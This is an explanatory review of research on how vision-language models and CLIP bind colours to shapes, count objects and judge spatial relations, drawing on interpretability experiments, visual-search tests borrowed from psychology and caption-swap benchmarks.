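# Binding, counting and spatial relations inside vision-language models

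## How a vision-language model handles an image, and how researchers look inside

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question about the image, and answers in text. Openly downloadable models, such as the LLaVA family and Alibaba's Qwen-VL family, name everyday objects well, but they sometimes attach a colour to the wrong object, miscount a handful of items or confuse left with right. Because anyone can run these models, researchers can record and change the numbers inside them while they process an image. These experiments trace how a model keeps track of which features belong to which object, counts objects and judges spatial relations, and where each process fails.

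If an image shows a red square to the left of a blue circle, a system that kept only a list of the features present (red, blue, square, circle) could not determine what colour the square is, because a blue square and a red circle would give the same list. The system could not count the shapes either, because adding a second red square would not change the list. Nor could it determine whether the square is left of the circle, because mirroring the image would reverse their positions but leave the list the same.

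### From patches to an answer

Most current models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, processes an image. The system crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The connector, a small network, then maps each vector to an image token, which is in the format that the language model takes as input. The language model processes the 576 image tokens, followed by the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words), as one sequence, layer by layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the language model accounts for more than 95% of the parameters.

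LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, an image network and a text network that OpenAI trained together so that an image and its matching caption receive similar vectors. Many other vision-language models use this kind of encoder, including Qwen3-VL, whose encoder has the SigLIP-2 design. Designers have also tried encoders trained only on images, but *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model learned slowly with one of these, DINOv3, and states that efficient training still requires an encoder aligned with language.

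Putting a grid of patches into a row separates vertical neighbours. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the number of the patch in row *r* and column *c* as *i* = *rW* + *c*, where *W* is the width of the grid in patches. In LLaVA-1.5, whose grid is 24 patches wide, the patch in row 5, column 3 is number 123, counting from zero. Its right-hand neighbour is number 124, but the patch directly below it is number 147. The model has to recover the two-dimensional layout from a position code, a signal that marks where each token lies.

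The order of the tokens also matters, because each token in the language model can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and the image comes before the question. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the image tokens therefore hold only what the image provides. The tokens over the red square carry the same content whichever of the three questions follows, so the model has to select what is relevant at the later text positions. To produce its answer, it multiplies the final vector at the last text position by an output matrix, which gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. For the colour question, "red" should get the highest probability.

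Newer models vary this design. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one image token. Extra connectors take features from three levels of the encoder and add them to the vectors in the first three layers of the language model. Because visual information enters at several depths, it is harder to establish which layer a piece of it first appears in.

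### Attention and the residual stream

At every position in the row the language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer consists of an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part reads the current vector and adds its output to it:

*h*(new) = *h*(old) + *a* + *m*

Here *a* is the output of attention and *m* is the output of the feed-forward network. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the vector at any depth is, apart from some rescaling between layers, the starting vector plus everything the earlier parts have added, so a researcher can study the contribution of a single part.

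Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head uses learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at every position up to that point, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. Ideally, a head at the end of "What colour is the square?" would have a query that matches the keys at the positions covering the square, so it would give those positions most of the weight and bring back a value that stands for red.

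Neo and colleagues found something close to this ideal for plain object recognition in LLaVA-1.5. They replaced the tokens over an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens on average, with an average vector that held no information about the image. The model lost 72% of its correct identifications in free descriptions, 51% in yes/no questions and 87% in open questions. It lost at most 2.4% when they replaced 40 random tokens instead. Replacing only the tokens directly over the object led to a loss of just 15% to 33%, so the neighbouring tokens also held some of the information. The researchers then stopped the last token from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. This made no difference in layers 1 to 10, but it reduced performance to 82% of the normal level in layers 15 to 24, and to 67% when applied across all layers. The last token therefore takes some information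 directly from these tokens, mostly in the middle and later layers, but a good deal evidently arrives through other tokens. The replacement test used easy images, with a single object of the target kind and fewer than four annotated objects in all, so it did little to test the model's ability to keep objects apart.

### The binding problem

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, contrast two ways to represent a scene. A conjunctive scheme has a separate representation for each combination of features, such as red square or blue square. A compositional scheme has one representation for red and one for square, and reuses them across objects. With ten colours and ten shapes, the first scheme needs 100 representations and the second needs 20. Adding ten sizes raises those figures to 1,000 and 30. Reuse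 also lets a network apply what it has learnt about red things to new cases, such as red triangles.

A red square beside a blue circle activates the same representations of red, blue, square and circle as a blue square beside a red circle. A network that stores features separately and reuses them can therefore confuse the features of two objects, which is called the binding problem. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear, and credit Frank Rosenblatt with first pointing out a simple form of it in neural networks, in 1961. Psychologists study the same difficulty in people, and feature integration theory holds that attention to one object at a time keeps its features together.

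Dividing the image into patches solves only part of the binding problem. The square and the circle lie under different tokens, but the encoder's own attention runs in all directions and can mix information between patches. The question identifies the square by a word and gives no location. The answer also has to pass through one vector at the last token, where contributions from both objects add up. Greff and colleagues attributed the binding problem to the way information travels in ordinary networks, along routes that training has largely fixed. Attention weakens that argument because its weights depend on the input, so a transformer (the type of network described here) is at least able to retrieve one object's features without the other's. How far trained models do so has to be tested by experiment.

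### Reading the internal vectors, and changing them

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. To test for colour, researchers could show a model a thousand pictures of squares, half red and half blue, and save the vector *h* from one layer at each square's position. A linear probe is a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, fitted so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for red and negative for blue. If the probe also sorts new pictures correctly, the vectors at that layer contain information about the square's colour.

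A probe may recover the colour even if the model makes no use of it. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), discusses the method's limitations at length. Networks pick up properties that don't help with their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that a probe recovered a property from a text network well above chance, even when that property was random noise. A powerful probe may also work out the property itself from partial information. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and treat their results as hypotheses to test with other methods. One such test erases the probe's direction *w* from the vector *h*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, and checks whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, the model relied on that information, provided the erasure removed nothing else. If they don't, the model may still use the information,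 because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the output matrix, which normally turns only the final layer's vectors into word scores. Over the red square, "red" or "square" might be among the top-scoring words. Neo and colleagues applied the lens to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and found fragments such as "diam", presumably from "diamond", on a patterned sweater. This is surprising because the model wasn't trained to predict words at those positions. However, the lens often misses the object word. Over 170 images with a large object, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens gave the right word at the best layer, and in Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%. Like a probe, the lens can also find information that doesn't affect the answer. In a picture of apples, number words appeared over background patches,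 but erasing those tokens did not change the model's description.

Liu and colleagues used both tools on the same photographs of household objects. At each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the row and column of every image token. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and layer 10 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They then applied the logit lens to the last token to see when the correct spatial relation ranked above three wrong ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on this test rose sharply after layer 19 and reached about 97% by the end. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it stayed near chance at every layer, even though the probes could recover the grid positions. However, the probes recovered only the position of each token, not the positions of objects such as the mug or the plate.

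To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they copy internal vectors, called activations, from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which researchers run a language model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one activation with the saved one, and compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". A shift towards "Paris" means the activation carried information about which landmark it was. Researchers then repeat this for other layers and positions. With the picture, they would save the vectors over the red square, paste them into a run on the same scene with a green square, and see whether the answer to the colour question changes from green to red.

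Patching can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. If two scenes differ only in the square's colour, patching between them cannot identify the parts of the model that register that the question concerns colour. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is *necessary*. If the output depends on two components together, restoring one does not fix the answer, but spoiling either breaks it. If each can stand in for the other, restoring either fixes the answer, but spoiling only one does not break it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such backup components do occur in language models and make important parts look less important than they are.

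Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given intermediate step. Liu and colleagues applied it to single attention heads. They paired a photograph with a copy from which they had digitally removed the target object, and pasted one head's activations from the first run into the second. Their score, the mediation fraction, is

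(*L*(removed) − *L*(patched)) / (*L*(removed) − *L*(original))

where *L* is a loss that falls as the model gives the correct answer more probability. If the loss is 2.0 without the object, 0.5 with it and 1.1 after the patch, the head has restored 0.9 of a gap of 1.5, or 60%. A negative score means that the pasted activations made matters worse.

The last tool, steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the answer in a predicted direction. For example, researchers can average the vectors over many red squares, subtract the average over many blue ones, and add the difference to the tokens over a blue square. If the model then answers "red", the direction has the expected effect, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may not be the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents the property. In the experiments of *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026),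 steering worked in vision-language models only when it covered all token positions, because the visual information is spread across them.

Researchers can apparently decode much more from a vision-language model's internal vectors than the model uses. Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 crowded photographs. For each wrong answer, they used probes based on logit-lens rankings and attention to check whether the model's internal vectors held evidence for both the object and its correct attribute. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for mistakes by the probes. When they raised the attention from the text to the object's region, this corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and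 12% of the others. That difference is consistent with the model failing to use evidence it holds, though most of the errors remained. However, the attribute probe used object outlines drawn by human annotators and looked for the colour inside them. The model has to find the right region on its own, and it may fail at this step of binding, when it matches a word such as "square" to a place in the image.

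## Visual search and counting tests taken from psychology

Psychologists have long studied how people match features to objects, using tasks that need only a picture and a response. Researchers can therefore give the same tasks to closed commercial models, whose internal vectors they cannot record. For this reason, *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) recommends visual search, the task of finding a particular item among many others.

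### Feature integration theory

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that vision works in two stages. The first registers simple features, such as colours and orientations, automatically and across the whole scene at once. In the second, attention moves from one location to the next and joins the features at each into an object. If this is right, a red letter among black ones should "pop out", meaning that it takes about the same time to find however many black ones there are. A target that differs from the other items (the distractors) only in its combination of features, or conjunction, should take longer to find with every added distractor, because the viewer has to check the items one at a time.

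In their first experiment, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, on cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. Each additional letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the response when the green T was present and 67.1 milliseconds when it was absent. A person who checks the letters one at a time and stops at the target checks about half of them on average when it is present and all of them when it is absent, so the first figure should be about half the second. The actual ratio was 0.43. When the target was instead either blue or an S, among the same distractors, each additional letter added only 3.1 milliseconds if the target was present. People overlooked only 4.9% of the green Ts, and 8.2% on the 30-letter cards, so having to find a combination of color and shape mainly slowed them down.

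If attention can't reach every object, features should sometimes combine wrongly. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported such errors, called illusory conjunctions, in 1982. According to the summary in *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, people who saw a brief flash of blue As and red Bs quite often reported a blue B or a red A. They made these errors more often than they reported a feature that wasn't there, as in a green A. It is less certain that a lack of attention caused the errors. A later study, *Illusory conjunctions*, points out that the condition with heavy demands on attention also differed in how long the display lasted, how predictable the locations were and how soon people responded.

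### Search and counting in the models of 2024

Campbell and colleagues gave search and counting tasks to four commercial models from 2024: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. For search, they made four sets of 1,000 images, two with flat shapes and two with rendered 3D objects. Each image had 4 to 50 distractors, and half the images also had a target. In the flat pop-out set, the target was a green circle among red circles. In the flat conjunction set, it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts. All four models scored 100% on pop-out, whatever the number of distractors. On conjunctions, they scored about 90% with five objects and much less as the number grew, where guessing would score 50%.

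Crowding alone can't explain the difference, because the pop-out images were just as crowded. However, the pop-out task required only colour, while the conjunction task also required the models to tell an L from a T. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) later tested other models on searches in which only the target's shape was unique. These models made few errors, apart from a moderate rise in crowded 3D scenes, so combining features seems to add difficulty beyond telling shapes apart.

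In the counting task, Campbell and colleagues used images of 1 to 20 objects and varied their feature entropy, the variety of colours and shapes. All objects had the same colour and shape in the low-entropy images, while each had a unique colour and a unique shape in the high-entropy images. Two intermediate conditions varied only colour or only shape. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. People have a similar limit, at about four to six items, when they have no time to count one by one.

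The models did best on the most varied images and worst on the uniform ones. The researchers suggest that objects that look alike draw on the same representations, so the model has more trouble keeping them apart. But in a picture of ten red squares, the model cannot mix up colours or shapes because they are all the same, and it has to keep only the squares' locations separate. Later experiments on Qwen2-VL examined the model's internal processing to look for the cause of errors in such feature-poor scenes.

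To measure the risk of confusion more directly, the researchers counted feature triplets. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different feature. An example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The X and the first triangle share a colour, and the two triangles share a shape. A model that registers green, yellow, X and triangle but loses track of which goes with which may report a yellow X, which is not in the picture. If all the objects in a scene are different, the number of triplets is

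*T* = Σ *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is the number of other objects with the same colour as object *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the number of others with the same shape. In the example only the green triangle contributes, and *T* = 1 × 1 = 1. A green star added to the scene gives the green triangle a second green companion, and *T* rises to 2.

The four models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 3D objects. The error score was the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. Errors rose with the number of objects and with the number of triplets. The triplet count leaves out some possible confusions, since a model can swap the colours of a red square and a blue circle without a third object. The effect of triplets is also hard to separate from the effect of repeated colours and shapes, because the researchers changed the triplet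 count by varying the diversity of colours and shapes.

Four image generators of the same period (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3 and Google's Parti and Muse) had similar limits. The researchers requested 1 to 10 instances of a food or an animal, and people counted the objects in the resulting images. The generators usually produced the right number up to about five, but did so much less often from six on. They also made more errors when the prompt described a scene with more triplets. Because these models generate images from text, the limits can't come only from how a vision encoder processes images.

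### From errors to representations

Campbell and colleagues conclude from these binding errors that the models' representations are compositional and interfere with one another when several objects are present. A conjunctive scheme, which gives each combination of features its own code, would have no separate features to mix up. On this view, training on multi-object tasks could remove the errors only by moving the model to such a scheme, and the model would then generalise less well to new combinations.

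This reasoning is indirect, because a model that overlooks objects or can't make out their shapes also gives wrong answers. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined the representations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B directly. They showed the model single letters in 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes, averaged the vectors for each combination over 81 positions, and calculated how similar each average was to every other. A green T is moderately similar to a green L and to a red T in an ideal compositional code, but similar only to itself in an ideal conjunctive code. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The figures were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma-3-12B.

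In search displays of 50 objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed more attention to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. This fits the interference account, but it doesn't show that the misdirected attention produced the wrong answers.

### Similar curves, different processes

Campbell and colleagues measured accuracy because a model has no obvious equivalent of human reaction time, and they compared the models to people who have to answer quickly. The comparison is loose because their search prompts told the models to describe each shape in the image before answering, which nobody could do at a glance. The models still made errors even though they could go through the objects one by one in words.

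*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reports that human reaction times help to predict where models fail, and proposes that the models lack serial visual processing. But a display may also be hard for people and models for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues examined this by giving identical images to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models from 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B. The target was a plain yellow square or cube among 4 to 256 items, in nine kinds of display, each in 2D and 3D. Over these 18 cases, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's error rates and 0.91 with people's response times.

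The models and people made different kinds of errors. People usually took longer when the target was absent, and were more accurate on those displays. The models tended towards one answer, which depended on the distractors. With yellow circles and blue squares as distractors, they missed at most 9% of the targets, but in the fullest displays they reported a target in more than half of the images that had none. With textured yellow squares, they almost never reported a target that wasn't there, but missed about half of the real ones in the fullest displays. Binding can't readily explain these misses, because the target was the only item without a texture, so the models didn't have to combine features to find it.

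Reasoning models offer a closer counterpart to reaction time because they write a variable number of tokens before answering. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) counts these tokens. In conjunction search, GPT-5.5 wrote 4.98 more tokens per added item when the target was present and 2.94 more when it was absent. On pop-out displays, its token count stayed flat as items were added. People show the reverse pattern in the data Wick used for comparison, taking 9.2 milliseconds per item when the target is present and 25.7 when it is absent. GPT-5.5 therefore does not seem to rule out a target by going through every item as people do. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens and was nearly always right, so a long written search is evidently not necessary.

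### Making a model take objects in turn

If interference between objects causes the errors, a model should do better when it deals with fewer objects at a time. Campbell and colleagues tested this with a visual analogy task. The model sees a source pair of shapes and has to choose which of two other pairs shows the same relation, such as same shape but different colours. When they put each pair in its own image instead of all three in one, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 80% to 91% in judging single relations and from 85% to 100% in listing all the features. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed the features perfectly either way, but chose the right pair only 56% of the time with one image and 60% with three, so interference was apparently not its main difficulty.

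Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, kept everything in one image. They drew three horizontal lines across it, numbered the four bands, and told the model to scan the image in sequence. Their search score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on images with a target and accuracy on images without one, so a model that always answers "no" scores zero. The table averages results over flat scenes of 20 to 50 objects for search and 10 to 20 for counting. Its last column covers counting in photographs.

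| Model | Search score, plain → lines | Counting, plain → lines | Photographs, plain → lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12.0% → 38.8% | 29.8% → 35.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 8.5% → 10.7% | 2.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6.3% → 19.1% | 29.2% → 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 5.8% → 40.8% | 18.9% → 17.3% |

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step without the lines worked less well. Izadi and colleagues argue that reasoning in words can't repair features the model has already mixed up in its image vectors.

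It is less clear that the lines work by separating the objects into smaller groups. In another test on GPT-4o, vertical lines and a full grid improved search about as much as horizontal lines did, but left counting accuracy at around 17%, no better than with a plain image. Horizontal lines brought it to 19% without numbers and 32% with the bands numbered. Qwen2.5-VL's large gain in counting is also uneven. With the lines, it was right on 45%, 59% and 77% of the images with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but on only 13% and 10% of those with 14 and 18. The lines make four bands, so the model may often have assumed that each band held the same number of objects, though this would not explain the 41% it scored with 10 objects.

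Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to go through the objects one at a time, writing each one's coordinates, shape and colour before the final answer, and another to answer directly. After training on images of 6 to 10 objects, the serial version also counted 11 to 15 objects well, whereas the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts. When searching among 50 objects, both versions were nearly perfect with a single target, as in training. Only the serial version remained accurate with several targets, although extra targets should make the task easier.

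The 0% overstates the contrast, because the direct version never had to answer with a number above 10 in training. The pointing version also numbers the objects as it goes, so the last label gives the count. But numbering is not the whole explanation, because a version that wrote numbered descriptions with dots in place of the coordinates did worse. On photographs, both the pointing and direct versions struggled even with object counts they had seen in training.

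The researchers also checked whether pointing in text is accompanied by serial attention inside the network. They used Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention was centred near the corresponding point in the image, most closely in layer 19. They then replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence. The model continued with the object after the later one and skipped those in between. When they substituted the pattern for an earlier object, the model did not start again from there, so it apparently keeps a record of what it has counted.

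### Commercial models in 2026

The strongest models of mid-2026 have largely solved the basic search task. In Wick's fullest conjunction displays, which had 32 letters and a red T as the target, GPT-4o scored 50% and o4-mini 54%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored 98% (49 out of 50 images). When the task was to count one to four Ts among Ls, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% and GPT-5.5 99.3%. This task did not include the higher counts at which the models of 2024 began to fail.

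The use of letters may have helped. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking to transcribe images of 15-by-15 grids with some cells filled. One version marked filled cells with hash signs and empty ones with full stops, and the other used plain black and white squares. Transcriptions were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cells reported as filled that were filled) and recall (the share of filled cells that the model found). When squares replaced the characters, F1 fell from 83% to 30% for Claude, from 84% to 39% for ChatGPT and from 63% to 29% for Gemini.

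Both versions reached the models as images, so reading the marks as characters evidently helped them locate the marks. Grid lines made little difference to Claude's score, but printing a small 1 or 0 inside each square brought it to 80% and Gemini's to 86%. ChatGPT reached only 51% with these labels. Levental used just fifteen grids, and three for the labelled squares, but the differences between characters and plain squares are large. The grids contain no colours or shapes that could be swapped, so the models are failing to attach marks to their locations.

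Models still make attribute errors on photographs. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 9,580 questions about 524 images, which showed groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars of different colours. They counted a wrong answer as a misbinding if it was true of another object in the group. Misbindings made up 5.8% of all answers from Gemini-3.5-Flash, 9.3% from Qwen3-VL-Plus, and between 13.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 34.0% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) from five open models. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes about position. If a model is asked where the red car is and names another place in the row, the answer counts as a misbinding because another car is there. Gemini's answers fitted no object in the group in 9.7% of cases, which was more often than it made misbindings.

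In all seven models, 77% to 85% of the misbindings came from an object next to the right one. But most of the groups have only three objects, so even random errors would often come from a neighbour. In a row of *n* objects, a random choice among the others hits a neighbour with an average probability of 2/*n*, or about 60% for this collection. The excess over 60% suggests that models confuse neighbours more than distant objects. Xu and colleagues also tried cropping the image around the target and having the model list every object with its attribute before answering. Each method helped some models but not others.

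## Red cube or blue cube: what CLIP's embeddings keep

CLIP encodes an image and a caption as vectors, called embeddings, and compares them to produce a single match score. If a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, the caption "blue cube and red sphere" scores about as well as the correct one. Either the embeddings don't record which colour goes with which shape, or they do and the score doesn't reflect it. The encoders need retraining if the information is missing, but a better way of reading the embeddings may be enough if it is there.

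### Why matching captions seldom requires binding

CLIP learns from batches of images with their captions. Its training objective is contrastive, which means that the model has to pick out each image's own caption from among the others. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, write the probability that a caption with embedding *t* belongs to an image with embedding *i* as

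*p*(*t* | *i*) = exp(*t*·*i*) / Σ exp(*t*′·*i*)

where the sum runs over all the competing captions *t*′. A second formula gives the probability of each image for a given caption, and training raises both probabilities for the true pairs. All embeddings have length one, so the dot product *t*·*i* is the cosine of the angle between them.

In an ordinary batch, the caption "red cube and blue sphere" appears alongside captions about dogs, beaches and birthday cakes, so an encoder that registers only red, blue, cube and sphere can still pick out the right one. If the batch also contained "blue cube and red sphere", and both captions had the same score, the probability of the correct caption could not exceed one half, and the loss, −ln *p*, could not fall below 0.69. Captions from the web rarely come with such close alternatives, so the objective does little to make the encoders represent binding.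 The likely result is bag-of-words behaviour, in which a model responds to the concepts in a caption but not to how they combine.

### Tests with swapped captions

In 2023, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested CLIP with captions that had the right words in the wrong arrangement. Their benchmark, ARO, covers attributes, relations between objects, and word order. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) cites this work as showing that CLIP frequently fails to tie attributes to their objects, and confirms the result on computer-rendered scenes of two objects. CLIP scored the correct caption higher than one with the colours swapped in 58% of test scenes with simple shapes and 50% of those with coloured animals, compared with 50% for guessing in both cases.

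In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2024), Martha Lewis and colleagues used captions that each name only one object. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, these might include "yellow sphere" and "yellow cube". Koishigarina and colleagues object that "yellow cube" takes its color from one object in the picture and its shape from the other, so a model trained to match whole scenes could favor that caption.

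Scrambled captions can also be so odd that a reader can reject them without seeing the picture, as with "a red moped on a helmet man" in ARO. In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much such cues help by pairing each caption with an unrelated image. They included a part of another benchmark, VALSE, where the wrong caption swaps the participants in an action. LLaVA-1.5 favoured the correct caption in 93.3% of cases with the right image and 88.5% with an unrelated one. CLIP scored 72.7% and 41.3%, so the wording worked against it. But on ARO's left-right captions, both models scored about 50% with unrelated images, the same as guessing. Those captions therefore test whether a model uses the picture, and CLIP scored only 49.6% on them even with the right image.

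### When embeddings add up

Trager and colleagues offer a geometric picture of how CLIP combines concepts. They studied phrases that join an attribute and a noun, such as "a red bike", and asked whether the embedding of each phrase is a sum:

*v*(red bike) = *u*₀ + *u*(red) + *u*(bike)

Here *u*₀ is the average embedding of all the phrases, and *u*(red) is the average embedding of the red ones minus *u*₀. These "ideal words" don't have to match the embedding of any actual word. If the sum is exact, going from "blue bike" to "red bike" adds the same vector as going from "blue house" to "red house". The researchers found that CLIP's embeddings are often close to this pattern.

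They also proved that the pattern is exact only when the attribute and the noun are independent given any image, according to the model's own probabilities. This follows from the exponential in the training objective, which turns a sum of vectors into a product of probabilities. For a picture of a single red cube, independence does no harm. For a red cube beside a blue sphere, a good model would give "red cube" and "blue sphere" a probability of one half each, and "blue cube" and "red sphere" zero. But each colour and each shape has a probability of one half, so under independence all four captions get one quarter. Perfectly additive text embeddings therefore can't pass the single-object test, however good the image encoder is.

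For captions that describe a whole scene, the difficulty arises if the scene's vector is also the sum of its objects' vectors. Write *r* and *b* for red and blue, and *c* and *s* for cube and sphere. The two scenes then have the vectors

red cube, blue sphere: (*r* + *c*) + (*b* + *s*)

blue cube, red sphere: (*b* + *c*) + (*r* + *s*)

These are the same four terms in a different order, so the vectors are identical, even after scaling to length one, and no probe could distinguish the two scenes.

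To separate them, the vector for an object needs an interaction term *m* that depends on the combination, as in *r* + *c* + *m*(*r*, *c*). The difference between the scenes is then

*m*(*r*, *c*) + *m*(*b*, *s*) − *m*(*b*, *c*) − *m*(*r*, *s*)

If *m* is a sum of a colour part and a shape part, this is zero again, but a product works. Let red be +1 and blue −1, let cube be +1 and sphere −1, and let *m* multiply the two values. The first scene gets (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 2, and the second gets (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −2. One extra coordinate with this value would be enough to distinguish the scenes.

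Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies in the embedding space itself, not only in training. They set out conditions that an ideal space of this kind should meet and claim to prove that no such space can correctly represent any two of basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. One step in their proof is to show that the embedding of a two-object image must be the sum of its objects' embeddings. They start from the mild requirement that an image of an apple and a pear should lie closer to "apple" than to some third thing. They then look for the embedding most similar to both objects and least similar to all others, and find that it is this sum.

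Requiring the optimum is stricter than the original requirement, because an embedding with a small interaction term would lie slightly off the optimum and could still be closer to "apple" than to any absent object. In a small-scale practical counterexample, Koishigarina and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions and kept its single dot product, and the model chose the correct caption for every two-object test scene. The proof is therefore better evidence that the goals conflict than that no trained encoder can satisfy them together.

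### Binding within each encoder

If CLIP's embeddings were pure sums, the colour of the cube would be missing from them. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with linear probes. They rendered 5,000 scenes in the style of CLEVR, a dataset of simple 3D scenes. Each scene contained two different shapes, chosen from cube, sphere and cylinder, and each shape had one of eight colours. For each shape, they trained one probe to read its colour from the image embedding and another to read it from the caption embedding. The test scenes contained pairs of coloured objects that had not occurred together in training. The probes were 96% accurate on images and 100% accurate on captions, compared with 12% for guessing.

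They repeated the test on images of two coloured animals. In an existing collection, the animal on the left was always blue or covered in grass and the one on the right was always red or made of stone, so a probe could have predicted the colour from the position. In a new collection without this shortcut, the probes still scored 95% on images and 100% on captions.

For comparison, the researchers trained encoders from scratch to report the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. If the encoders had kept only the colours, the probes should have scored about 56%, because they would be right half the time when the two objects differ in colour and always right in the one scene in eight where the colours match. The comparison encoders, especially the text encoder, evidently kept some binding information without being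 trained to. This makes them a weaker control, but CLIP's image encoder still scores far above both 66% and 56%.

As the number of objects in a scene rose from two towards ten, the accuracy of probes for binding fell from about 90% to about 60% on image embeddings, but stayed above 80% on text embeddings. The researchers also adapted the conjunction search of Campbell and colleagues, in which the task is to find a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on the image embedding detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. But accuracy stayed at chance when they used CLIP's own score to compare the image with captions that did or did not mention a red sphere.

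### A linear correction

These results suggest that both embeddings contain the binding but represent it differently, so their dot product does not capture it. Koishigarina and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.20 between the weights of the image and text probes on the simple shapes. They therefore kept both encoders frozen, inserted a matrix *A* between the two embeddings, and scored each pair by *i*·(*At*). They initialized the matrix as the identity, which leaves the score unchanged, then trained it with the contrastive objective, using swapped captions as extra negatives. Afterwards, the cosine similarity between the probes was 0.75.

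The table gives accuracy before and after the correction. The first two rows come from a large CLIP model with a matrix trained on scenes of the same kind. The other rows come from a smaller CLIP model with a matrix trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Test | CLIP | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, correct or swapped colours | 58% | 95% |
| Coloured animals, correct or swapped colours | 50% | 94% |
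| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% |
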